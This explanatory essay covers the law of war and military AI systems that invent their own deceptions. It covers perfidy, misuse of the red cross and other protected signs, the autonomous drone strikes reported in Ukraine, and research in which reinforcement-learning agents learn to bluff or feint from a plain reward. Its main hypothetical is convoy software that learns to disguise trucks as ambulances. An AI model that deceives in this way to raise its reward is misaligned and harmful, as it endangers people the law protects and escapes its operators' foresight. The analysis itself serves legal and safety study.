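# Military AI that invents its own deceptions and the law of war

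## The question and the background it needs

Suppose an army trains software to run its supply convoys and rewards it only for each convoy that arrives undamaged. Over many simulated journeys, the software tries different routes, times of day and vehicle markings. It learns to make the trucks look like ambulances, because those draw almost no fire. No engineer programmed that trick, and the law of war forbids it.

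International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It allows many kinds of deception, called ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys, feigned attacks and false radio traffic. But armies may not exploit the protection that the law gives to the wounded, people who surrender, civilians and relief workers. The best-known form of that abuse is perfidy, in which a fighter leads enemies to believe that the law protects them or requires them to protect someone else, and then betrays that belief to kill, injure or capture them.

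In 2023, Christie, Ertan, Adomaitis and co-authors asked how anyone can make sure that deceptions stay within IHL if autonomous weapons work out winning ones for themselves. They added that this seems to require people to understand and explain how the weapons arrive at their strategies. The problem and the proposed remedy are separate, because a safeguard that blocks a forbidden act might work without any explanation.

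### Whom the law binds

IHL consists of treaties and of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. The main modern rules on deception are in Articles 37 to 39 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. IHL binds states, organised armed groups that take part in a conflict, and individuals, whom courts can punish for war crimes.

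The law of war places no duties on machines. A drone cannot join a treaty or stand trial. In 2019, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, took the same view when they adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under the first, international humanitarian law applies in full to every weapon system. Under the second, humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that an AI system is a tool and that people are responsible for using it lawfully.

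A system cannot itself obey the law, so the phrase "a system that follows IHL" can only be shorthand for one that people can use lawfully in the conditions for which they intend it. A rifle passes easily, because a soldier can choose a lawful target and the bullet goes roughly where the barrel points. The convoy software fails because its users cannot foresee what they are ordering, and a commander who switches it on may end up sending ammunition forward under a red cross.

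Lawyers disagree about how much trouble this causes. Some hold that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does, including behaviour it has learned. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that law written around human decisions works badly when no human makes the final one. He also notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

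### Three kinds of system

The question applies to more than armed drones. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI covers autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations, and a learned deception could appear in any of them.

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without a human decision after launch. It would deceive physically, through how it moves, what it looks like, what signals it sends, or whether it lies still as if wrecked.

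A cyber-defence agent is software that watches a computer network and responds to intruders by itself, for instance by cutting off an infected machine. Defenders already routinely use honeypots, which are decoy servers full of worthless files, to waste intruders' time and reveal their methods. An agent that learned from experience might discover a digital version of the ambulance trick by finding that intruders leave a military server alone when it presents itself as a hospital's.

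Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also draft plans and give advice. Moffett writes that the United States used Anthropic's model Claude in its operation in Venezuela at the start of 2026. Older decision-support software does related work. Israel's Lavender reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza, and the American Maven system helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. Moffett judges that using AI to inform strikes has so far been more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than using weapons that act alone.

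These systems differ in where a person could catch an unlawful idea. An officer normally sees a language model's plan and can reject it, but an officer in a hurry may not notice that a route works only because the vehicles look like aid trucks. A weapon or a cyber agent may act in seconds with nobody watching. If a weapon learned its tactics in training, though, testers have some chance of finding them before it is used, whereas a language model can write a plan mid-operation that no tester has seen.

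### How such systems learn

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. Engineers supply the available actions, a simulator or real environment in which to try them, and a rule for scoring the outcomes, but they do not supply the tactics. Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that converts a description of the situation into a probability for each possible action. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts those numbers to make the actions that preceded high scores more likely.

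Suppose the convoy earns a reward of 1 for arriving undamaged and 0 otherwise. If ordinary trucks get through 70 times in 100, their average reward is 0.70. If trucks that look like ambulances get through 95 times in 100, theirs is 0.95. Training moves the policy towards the higher reward, and so towards the disguise. The reward includes no penalty for misusing the red cross, so training treats painting one on a truck no differently from painting the truck green. The disguise scores 0.95 only because the simulated enemy holds fire at ambulances, as the law requires. If that enemy shot at everything, the policy would never learn to disguise trucks as ambulances.

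Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. For example, one copy runs a convoy and another sets an ambush. When the ambusher learns to watch a certain road, the convoy's old policy starts to lose, and training pushes it towards a new one, to which the ambusher must then adapt. Because the process needs no human examples, human experience doesn't limit what it finds. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes, learning systems can exploit openings that their designers did not foresee.

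A deception can also arise without any training on the task. A planning system, including a language model, may compare several courses of action for its mission and pick a deceptive one because it looks likely to succeed. Self-taught deception is any deceptive strategy that a system found through training or planning and that no person specified.

Engineers train much of the AI in today's drones by a simpler method, showing a network many labelled pictures until it can pick out a tank or a fuel container. Such a network can mistake a bus for a tank, but it does not work out how to deceive an enemy, for example by disguising a tank.

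### Why armies want machines that deceive

Cheap drones and sensors have made it very hard to move near a front line unseen. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that hiding no longer protects troops who have to move, and that they must instead mislead the enemy watching them. Maurin worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that makes decoys, so the article is first-hand testimony from someone with a commercial interest in the subject.

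Its central episode took place on the night of 5 January 2025. Ukrainian troops were due to occupy a trench the next day, but their command post did not know which side held it. Knowing that Russian forces were listening to the radio, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner, and the group began to search the position. The false message had revealed that the Russians held the trench. Maurin's unit later used the same method to cover evacuations, pretending to hold ground while the survivors left from somewhere else. Misleading radio traffic like this is a standard ruse.

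Since 2024, Maurin writes, Russia has sent unarmed decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, along with its attack drones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that the decoy looks like an armed Shahed or Geran drone on a defender's screen. Maurin cites media reports that decoys make up half of the swarms. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Even a $300,000 missile costs at least thirty times as much as the decoy it destroys. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500 and reverses this cost advantage, and with its own long-range decoy, the Spectr.

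People devised all of these deceptions, in some cases using a machine to carry them out. In the second half of the argument, Maurin proposes that deception should now target the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the enemy commander, and that armies should coordinate it from the smallest unit up to the corps. Maurin separates these proposals from the evidence. The deception at the trench worked on people, and Maurin has not seen deception work on automated classifiers in the field. Some targeting chains are also not automated. Maurin hypothesizes that a good decoy will either put a false picture into the chain or, at worst, use up analysts' attention and classifiers' capacity before they reject it.

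Maurin expects a new fake signature to work only briefly, because a classifier trained on confirmed examples will then recognise it. If that is right, the advantage goes to whoever produces new deceptions fastest, and an army would have a strong motive to have software invent them. Maurin also proposes to measure success by whether the enemy spends more on a decoy than the deceiver did and whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom to act. An engineer could easily turn either measure into a reward for training the software, but neither distinguishes a lawful decoy, such as a foam drone, from an unlawful one, such as a false ambulance.

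### How autonomous weapons had become by late 2026

Christie and co-authors wrote that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist, but a few cases have since come to light. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of a one-off test about two years earlier, in which a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met. The quadcopters reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

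The best-documented case is a Russian strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to steer them by, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where it picks the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank, from the types it has learned to recognise. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear a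 building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the story. The reporters saw two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. The missing antennas are hard to explain if a person was flying the aircraft. Meduza notes that until then, machine vision had been used on a large scale only in the last moments of an attack, to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen.

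By December the practice seemed to be spreading. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that electronic jamming over Kyiv forces Russian drones to select targets with their on-board systems. In Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (2026), he also says that some drones hit whatever is below them once jamming has thrown them off course. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reports that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Two weeks earlier, activists at UN talks in Geneva had still said that such strikes occurred only in select instances, with no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those talks ended with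 an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

Choosing a target is a much narrower skill than devising a stratagem, and none of these accounts describes a weapon that devised its own tactic. People chose the gas station, loaded the terrain images and decided to attack in waves. However, the learning continues after the weapons leave the factory. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts have warned about Russia's recent daytime raids with dozens of jet-powered drones. The raids are less effective than night attacks, and the analysts think one purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

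## Lawful ruses, perfidy and misuse of protected signs

Three rules determine whether a deception in war is lawful, whoever or whatever thought of it. The first permits ruses. The second prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The third prohibits misuse of signs such as the red cross and the white flag, and restricts the use of other armies' uniforms and insignia. An army can break the second or third rule without breaking the other, but people often confuse the two because the usual example, an attack from a fake ambulance, breaks both.

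### Ruses

Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of ruses, but the list is not exhaustive. Any act meant to mislead an enemy or provoke them into recklessness is a ruse if it breaks no other rule of the law of war and does not invite the enemy to rely on legal protection. A new kind of deception is therefore lawful unless a rule prohibits it.

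The condition about other rules excludes some deceptions that involve no appeal to legal protection. A booby-trapped toy, for example, is not a ruse, because a separate rule bans booby-traps on objects likely to attract civilians. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) lists that ban as Rule 80 of the customary rules the ICRC identified.

The law of war has long permitted ruses. The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its armies in 1863, called deception "a just and necessary means of hostility". Article 24 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a treaty on land warfare, allows ruses. A ruse may be lethal. For example, troops may lawfully fake a withdrawal and then ambush their pursuers.

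In *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (2015), the Australian military lawyers Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis found no rule against disguising an armed drone as a bird, since the law of war gives animals no special protection. They were unsure whether such a drone would have to carry military markings. They reasoned similarly about underwater vehicles shaped like fish, one of which the US Navy tested in 2014. A sailor who mistakes such a vehicle for a fish and lets it pass has misjudged a threat, but no legal duty prevented the sailor from attacking it.

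### What makes a deception perfidious

Perfidy under Article 37(1) has four elements: an act that invites the enemy's confidence, a belief about legal protection, an intent to betray that confidence, and a resulting death, injury or capture. An act that lacks any of these does not violate the article, but it may still break another rule.

Hiding from an enemy does not invite his confidence, so neither an ambush from behind a hedge nor an attack from an unmarked truck is perfidy. Henderson and colleagues point out that armies need not mark their land vehicles, though they must not mark them falsely. Armies also need not label their computer networks as military. Even fighting without a uniform is not always perfidy. Article 44(3) requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, but makes an exception for those who cannot. They do not commit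 perfidy if they carry their arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it.

The confidence must concern protection under the law of war. An enemy may believe that the law protects them, as when officers walk out to talk under a white flag, or that it obliges them to spare someone else, as when a soldier stops shooting at a man who seems to be wounded. The article's examples are feigning negotiation or surrender, wounds or sickness, civilian status, and the status of UN or neutral personnel. According to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a protection that rests on morality or on some other body of law is not enough. A soldier who uses a whimpering dog to lure an enemy into the open exploits the enemy's kindness but does not meet this requirement, because no rule of war protects people who rescue dogs.

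The deceiver must also intend to betray the belief. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then panics and grabs a rifle, did not feign the surrender. Henderson and colleagues note that the treaty does not make clear whether to judge this intent from the outside or by what the attacker actually had in mind. Intent is the hardest element to apply when no person chose the deception.

Finally, somebody must die, suffer injury or fall into enemy hands because of the deception. Using the same trick to blow up an empty radar station does not violate Article 37, nor does a cyber operation that only damages property or has no effect outside computers. The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what a prosecutor has to prove, require the killer to have used the victim's belief in killing that victim.

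Because the prohibition requires a result, it doesn't cover a soldier who feigns surrender, shoots and misses, even though he has met every other condition. Watts (2014), in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, uses "simple perfidy" for a deception that fits the definition but harms nobody. He distinguishes it from prohibited perfidy and from the grave perfidy that treaties treat as a war crime. The Lieber Code was stricter and allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, argues that the law should punish attempts again.

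### A strike aircraft in civilian paint

These elements were at issue in a recent American case. On 2 September 2025 a US aircraft attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, and killed 11 people. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* (2026) that the aircraft was painted like a civilian one and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. A legal specialist told them that the attack was a war crime if the people on the boat could see the aircraft and did not flee or surrender because its paint tricked them.

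In *Perfidious planes?*, Dunlap (2026), a former US Air Force lawyer, disagreed on almost every point. Dunlap argued that an aircraft can look civilian without claiming legal protection, that traffickers fly civilian aircraft too, and that a plane taking part in hostilities loses its protection whatever its colour. The aircraft was broadcasting a military tail number, and the same newspaper had reported in September that the people on the boat spotted a military aircraft stalking them and turned back.

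If that earlier report is right, Dunlap wins the argument, because an attacker cannot exploit a belief that the victims never held. The broadcast is weaker evidence. The specialists replied that the crew probably could not receive it, and Dunlap answered only that smugglers have been buying scanners to detect drones. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the plane belonged to a fleet painted in civilian colours for use where the usual military grey would be a disadvantage, and that nobody had painted it for this strike. So someone chose a civilian look for its advantage, but that choice alone does not prove an intent to betray a belief in legal protection. In any case, the rule on perfidy applies only in an armed conflict, and most of the specialists quoted in the newspapers have denied that there was one.

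Lawyers also disagree about disguised objects. In 2008 a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle killed Imad Mughniyah, a leader of the armed group Hezbollah, in Damascus. Henderson and colleagues record that in 2015 Rogier Bartels argued that killing with military equipment disguised as a civilian object is perfidy, and Kevin Jon Heller argued that it is not. The treaty's example is feigning "civilian, non-combatant status", a phrase that fits people better than objects. The question remains open, and it matters for any weapon that could pass as a civilian vehicle.

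### Emblems, flags and uniforms

Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other emblems, signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for. It also prohibits deliberate misuse of other internationally recognised protective signs, including the white flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, and any use of the UN emblem without the UN's permission. A violation does not require that anyone be deceived or hurt, so a truck carrying ammunition under a red cross breaches the article even if nobody sees it.

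Kwik and Wiese, in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), quote a standard commentary in which Bothe and co-authors likewise call improper use a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". Kwik and Wiese infer that it makes no difference whether a system's operators intended or foresaw the misuse. The article's wording supports this inference for the red cross, where a breach requires only improper use, but supports it less well for the white flag, where the article prohibits misusing the sign "deliberately".

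Armies can also abuse a genuine emblem. Article 12 forbids them to use medical units to shield military targets, and Article 28 forbids them to seek any military advantage from medical aircraft, which may not carry equipment for gathering intelligence. A commander who sends a real ambulance at the head of an ammunition convoy so that the enemy will hold fire acts unlawfully, even though the ambulance's markings are genuine.

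Article 39 bans any use of neutral states' flags, emblems, insignia or uniforms in an armed conflict. It also bans using those of the enemy during attacks or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". The listed items are all visible and do not include enemy passwords, codes and call signs, which armies have long used as ruses.

The article does not change the older law of naval warfare, which is more permissive. A warship may sail under a false flag, even a neutral one, if it raises its own before it opens fire. It may not pose as a hospital ship, a passenger liner with civilians aboard or a vessel on a humanitarian mission, and it may not fake distress in order to attack. Many people concluded that only perfidy could explain why the Australian cruiser Sydney came fatally close to the German raider Kormoran in 1941. Henderson and colleagues report that an Australian inquiry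 spent 34 pages on these theories in 2009 and found no evidence for any of them.

### Older treaties, custom and war crimes

The rules in Additional Protocol I also appear in customary law, as listed by Henckaerts, and in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. These versions differ from the Protocol's in ways that can decide a case.

| | Hague Regulations, 1907 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Customary rules, ICRC study | Rome Statute, 1998 |
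|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruses | Lawful (Art. 24) | Lawful (Art. 37(2)) | Lawful (Rule 57) | No crime |
| Perfidy | Killing or wounding "treacherously" (Art. 23(b)) | Killing, injuring or capturing (Art. 37(1)) | Killing, injuring or capturing (Rule 65) | Killing or wounding, in wars between states and civil wars |
| Protected signs | Improper use of the white flag and medical emblems (Art. 23(f)) | Improper use or deliberate misuse (Art. 38) | Improper use (Rules 58–61) | Only with death or serious injury, in wars between states |
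| Enemy insignia | Improper use (Art. 23(f)) | Use in attacks or to help operations (Art. 39(2)) | Improper use (Rule 62) | Only with death or serious injury, in wars between states |
| Neutral insignia | No rule | Any use (Art. 39(1)) | Any use (Rule 63) | No crime |

The Hague Regulations do not define "treacherously". Scholars disagree about whether it means the same as "perfidiously" and whether the newer article replaces the older one for states that have accepted both. Most scholars use the 1977 definition, which the Elements of Crimes restate.

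The Rome Statute criminalizes less than the Protocol forbids. Taking prisoners by perfidy violates Article 37, but the International Criminal Court cannot try anyone for it. Marking an ammunition truck with a red cross violates Article 38, but is a crime under the statute only if it results in death or serious injury. Dörmann, in a 2002 commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, noted that no international court had yet decided a case on treacherous killing in a civil war, so the new court would have to develop the law itself.

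Most wars today are civil wars, and few treaty rules cover them. Additional Protocol II, which applies to civil wars, has no rule on perfidy. Its draft included a rule on ruses, but according to *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the ICRC study, the drafters deleted it at the last moment as part of a deal to shorten the text. The case for a customary prohibition of perfidy rests partly on the Tadić case of 1995, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the ban applies in civil wars too. The tribunal relied in part on a Nigerian Supreme Court ruling that rebels must not pretend to be civilians while engaged in military operations. Henderson and colleagues call the question "not entirely settled", but they accept that the Rome Statute may have made the doubts about Tadić outdated. Henckaerts lists the bans on perfidy and on misuse of protective emblems as binding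 in all wars, but the bans on enemy and neutral insignia as only "arguably" binding in civil wars.

### Where states disagree

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are also outside it. The Hague Regulations and customary law apply to these states instead. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, as quoted in the *International cyber law: interactive toolkit*, prohibits perfidy "to kill or wound" but adds that inviting false confidence to capture enemy personnel may be lawful. The ICRC holds that customary law also prohibits using perfidy to capture them.

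A 2008 hostage rescue by Colombia's army illustrates that difference. Soldiers posing as a humanitarian organisation arrived in a white helicopter, freed hostages held by FARC guerrillas and captured two of the guerrillas, all without killing anyone. On the ICRC's reading of customary law, the capture was perfidy, yet almost no government objected. Their silence is some evidence for the American view, though states may simply have been glad to see the hostages free. The American view would not excuse a soldier who made such a capture under a red cross, because misusing the emblem is unlawful even if nobody is harmed or captured.

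States disagree more sharply about the use of enemy insignia. On the narrow view, a soldier may wear the enemy's uniform to slip through the lines but must take it off before fighting. The broader prohibition in Article 39(2) also covers disguises that merely protect an operation. Canada joined the Protocol with a reservation against that broader part. Supporters of the narrow view cite the trial of Otto Skorzeny, whose German troops wore American uniforms in the Ardennes in 1944. An American military court acquitted Skorzeny and the other accused but gave no reasons, and two commentators quoted by the Case Matrix Network conclude that the verdict settles very little. Kwik and Wiese conclude that if a network disguised itself as the enemy's to avoid attack, the broad view would prohibit the disguise and the narrow view would allow it.

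### Why the line runs where it does

Soldiers who see a white flag or a red cross usually cannot check whether it is genuine, and they hold their fire because it nearly always is. Suppose 20 real ambulances cross a sector every day, and the other side adds 60 ammunition trucks marked with red crosses. Three in four of the vehicles showing the sign are now military targets, and the soldiers watching the road have strong reason to start shooting. The trucks may get through safely for a week, but the wounded then lose their protection for the rest of the war, probably on both sides, since an army whose ambulances come under fire is unlikely to keep sparing the enemy's.

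A dummy tank makes the enemy waste a missile and perhaps become slower to shoot at tanks, which endangers nobody whom the law protects. Lawful and unlawful deceptions can be equally clever, dishonest and deadly to the soldiers they fool, but they differ in their effect on third parties who later depend on the signal. This also explains why a violation of Article 38 requires no victim. Even a false emblem that fools nobody gives the enemy a reason to doubt the next true one.

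By that standard, Article 37 is too narrow. Someone who feigns surrender to destroy a bridge teaches the enemy to distrust surrender as much as someone who does it to kill a sentry. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* makes this criticism, arguing that the present law fails in its own purpose of preventing people from abusing its protections. The criticism seems right, but states accepted the narrow text, and a lawyer has to apply it.

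### Four pairs of cases

In each of these pairs the people who suffer the deception are human soldiers, and the two deceptions work in much the same way.

An infantry team fires its only missile at an inflatable tank. The launch gives away its position, and artillery kills the team. This is a lawful ruse, because no one is obliged to spare a tank. If the same army paints red crosses on a truck full of shells and drives it through an enemy checkpoint to deliver them, and no one is hurt, it has misused the emblem but has not committed perfidy. If soldiers jump out at the checkpoint and shoot the guards who waved them through, it is both, and a grave breach of the Protocol. Insurgents in Iraq did something close to this on 19 January 2011, when an ambulance bomb at a police station in Diyala killed five people and wounded 76, most of them civilians, according to Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International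 Armed Conflicts*. A truck with the shape and colour of an ambulance but no emblem is a harder case. If it only delivers shells, Article 38 does not clearly cover it, and Article 37 does not cover it at all.

Maurin's false radio call about the trench near Pokrovsk was lawful because it led the Russian listeners to believe only that an enemy was there, and they were free to attack an enemy. It would still have been lawful if Maurin had used Russian call signs. Sending a false medical transponder signal, however, is unlawful. An annex to the Protocol sets out light, radio and electronic signals that medical transports can use to identify themselves, and Article 18 forbids using the signals reserved for them for any other purpose. Transmitting such a signal from an armed drone is therefore a breach from the moment the drone takes off. If an anti-aircraft crew recognises the signal and holds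 its fire, and the drone's operator takes advantage of this to kill the crew, the operator has also committed perfidy.

Feigned retreat, one of the oldest tricks in war, is lawful because retreating troops are legitimate targets and the law gives their pursuers no reason to believe they are safe. Troops who feign surrender rely on the enemy's obedience to Article 41, which forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. If they shoot the soldiers who come forward to accept it, they have committed perfidy. Raising a white flag merely to gain time for a withdrawal is misuse of the flag but not perfidy, because it kills nobody. Similarly, a soldier may play dead to escape capture, but not to shoot a medic. A drone that lies still as if wrecked doesn't raise this problem, because the legal protection of the wounded doesn't extend to damaged machines.

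The cyber pair is the least certain. Suppose a military logistics server is disguised as a parcel company's so that the enemy's hackers ignore it. Kwik and Wiese consider this disguise permissible, like camouflage, if it is purely defensive. Henderson and colleagues write that marking a military website or internet address as civilian would be perfidious, but they have in mind cyberattacks that contribute to someone's death, injury or capture, which a purely defensive disguise does not.

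If the same server displays a red cross, its operators breach Article 38 at once. If it shows no emblem and only claims to belong to the ICRC, the law is less clear, because states wrote the rule for physical objects, and lawyers dispute whether a domain name, an internet address or metadata can count as a sign. Article 44 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 restricts the words "Red Cross" as well as the emblem, so a false site that used the name would probably be unlawful too. Sending an enemy officer a false e-mail invitation to meet the ICRC is clearly perfidy if gunmen waiting there kill, injure or capture the officer.

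### Sorting a deception

These questions sort most deceptions. A single act can break several rules, so a "yes" early in the list does not end the inquiry.

1. Does the deception use a sign, signal or name that the law reserves, such as the red cross, the white flag, the UN emblem or a medical transponder code, without a right to it? If so, it is unlawful even if it fools and harms nobody, though for the white flag the misuse must be deliberate.
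2. Does it use another state's flag, insignia or uniform? On land and in the air, neutral ones are off limits, and so are the enemy's during an attack. Outside an attack, the answer for enemy ones depends on which states are fighting. Spies and warships have rules of their own, and in civil wars both bans are only arguable.
3. Does it hide a military target behind a real ambulance, hospital or group of civilians? If so, it is unlawful even though nothing about them is false.
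4. Does it break any other rule, such as the ban on agreeing to a ceasefire in order to attack by surprise?
5. Does it invite enemies to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone? If not, and the earlier answers are also "no", it is a ruse.
6. Did someone intend to betray that belief, and did a person die or suffer injury because of it? If so, it is perfidy. If the only result was a capture, it is perfidy under Additional Protocol I and on the ICRC's view of custom, but not on the American view.

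Neither the ban on perfidy nor the ban on misusing protected signs covers a deception that invites the enemy to believe something is legally protected but harms no one and uses no reserved sign. Examples are a military server that poses as a company's and an ammunition truck that looks like an ambulance but carries no emblem.

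## How a learning system arrives at a deception nobody taught it

A system may contribute only the timing of a deception, or it may come up with the whole idea. The more it contributes, the harder it usually is for engineers and lawyers to foresee the result.

### Four degrees of invention

Suppose the convoy from the opening example carries an inflatable dummy truck, and the software learns to inflate it near bridges, where ambushes are common. The system only chooses when to use a decoy that its programmers gave it. A lawyer who has inspected the dummy truck already knows what the deception will be.

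A system can also combine permitted actions into a deception. Suppose the software controls only the routes, speeds and departure times of military trucks. It may learn that more trucks arrive when they closely follow a relief agency's vehicles, because the enemy then holds fire. A lawyer who checked the list of actions would find nothing wrong with it, since each choice is harmless by itself. But together the choices hide a military target behind civilians, which the law forbids.

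A more inventive system finds a new signal. If the software controls the trucks' lights, it may learn to flash them in a pattern that makes enemy drones turn away, and the engineers may not know why it works. Perhaps the drones' image classifier associates the pattern with ambulances, in which case the software has learned to imitate an ambulance although nothing in its training data mentioned one.

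Finally, a language model can plan a deception in words. If asked to get a convoy through, it may propose painting red crosses on the trucks because armies rarely fire at ambulances. It doesn't need simulated journeys to come up with this, since people have written about the trick many times, and it can draw on any other stratagem in its training text.

### Why a search for reward leads to bluffing

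It is hard to say whether a program believes or wants anything, so researchers usually define machine deception by its effects. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, give more exact conditions. A system sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief that differs from the system's own information, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes do not count, because the chatbot gains nothing from them. Neither definition settles whether a machine can have the intent that the law of perfidy requires.

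A small betting game shows how deception can arise from a reward defined without reference to it. The pot holds 1. Half the time the bettor has a strong hand, which always wins if the players show their cards, and half the time a weak hand, which always loses. Only the bettor sees the hand. The bettor can give up the pot or bet 1. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, can fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or match the bet and see the cards.

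Let *q* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller who folds wins nothing more. A caller who calls wins 2 against a bluff, the pot plus the bet, and loses 1 against a strong hand. On average, calling therefore earns

2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1.

This is zero when *q* is one third, so the caller then does equally well by calling or folding. If fewer than one bet in three is a bluff, the caller should always fold, and if more are, the caller should always call.

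Over 100 hands, 50 strong and 50 weak, a bettor who bets every strong hand wins these amounts:

| Weak hands bluffed | Share of bets that are bluffs | Winnings if the caller always folds | Winnings if the caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 25 | 25 of 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All 50 | 50 of 100 | 100 | 50 |

A caller who notices the bettor's habits will choose whichever response loses less money. Against this caller, a bettor who never bluffs wins 50, and so does one who bluffs with every weak hand. A bettor who bluffs with half the weak hands wins 75 whatever the caller does.

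Suppose a program learns this game by playing against a copy of itself, with money as its only reward. At first it bets at random. The copy folds to some of the bluffs, so training makes bluffing more frequent. The copy then learns to call more often, bluffs start to lose money, and the program bluffs less. With simple training methods, the bluffing rate may keep rising and falling around one in three without settling there, but the program does not stop bluffing. It bluffs because it has private information, the other player has to guess at that information, and the guess affects the reward. The same conditions nearly always hold for commanders in war.

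The table also shows why the simulated enemy matters so much in the convoy example. An enemy programmed never to fire on ambulances is like a caller who always folds, against whom the best strategy is always to bluff, so the convoy software would mark every truck as an ambulance. If the enemy also learned, the software would mark more trucks until shooting at ambulances made sense for the enemy, and would then mark fewer.

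Engineers sometimes deliberately build deception into a system's objective. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that travels to one of several possible destinations while an observer tries to guess which. It describes the general task as a weighted sum, (1 − ω) times the ordinary reward plus ω times a measure of deception. One of its methods picks moves that keep several destinations plausible for as long as possible. In an experiment, 69 people who knew the agent might be deceiving them identified its true destination less reliably than they did with an honest agent. Nobody chose the particular routes, but the designers made deception part of the objective and could remove it by setting ω to zero. In the betting game, the bluffs come from the ordinary reward, so there is no separate deception term to remove.

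### Deceptions that grew out of a score

*Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments* (Ganger and Leal, 2022) describes an experiment at General Dynamics Mission Systems, a defence contractor, that used a reward nearly as simple as the betting game's. The researchers trained agents on a toy version of electronic warfare. Each side had a tank and a command post on a small grid and tried to send more intelligence to its command post than the other side did. A side could jam only one of the three radio bands at each step. An agent received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and had no human games to copy and no hints about tactics. The researchers trained three agents separately, each for 500 rounds of 100 games.

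The agents learned to deceive by combining permitted actions in a particular order, which Ganger and Leal call a "bait-and-switch". An agent set its transmitter to one band and its receiver to another, so nothing could get through yet. The opponent had to guess which band to jam. The agent then switched the device on the jammed band to the clear one and sent one unit of intelligence before the opponent could react.

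It is debatable whether this was deception. Both sides could see the whole board, so the opponent held no false belief about where anything was. It couldn't cover two threats at once, like a chess player facing a fork. The agents also made moves with no apparent purpose, such as transmitting on a band the intended receiver could not use. Ganger and Leal attribute these to chance, since the reward did not penalise wasted effort. Someone looking for feints in the record could easily have mistaken one of these moves for a feint.

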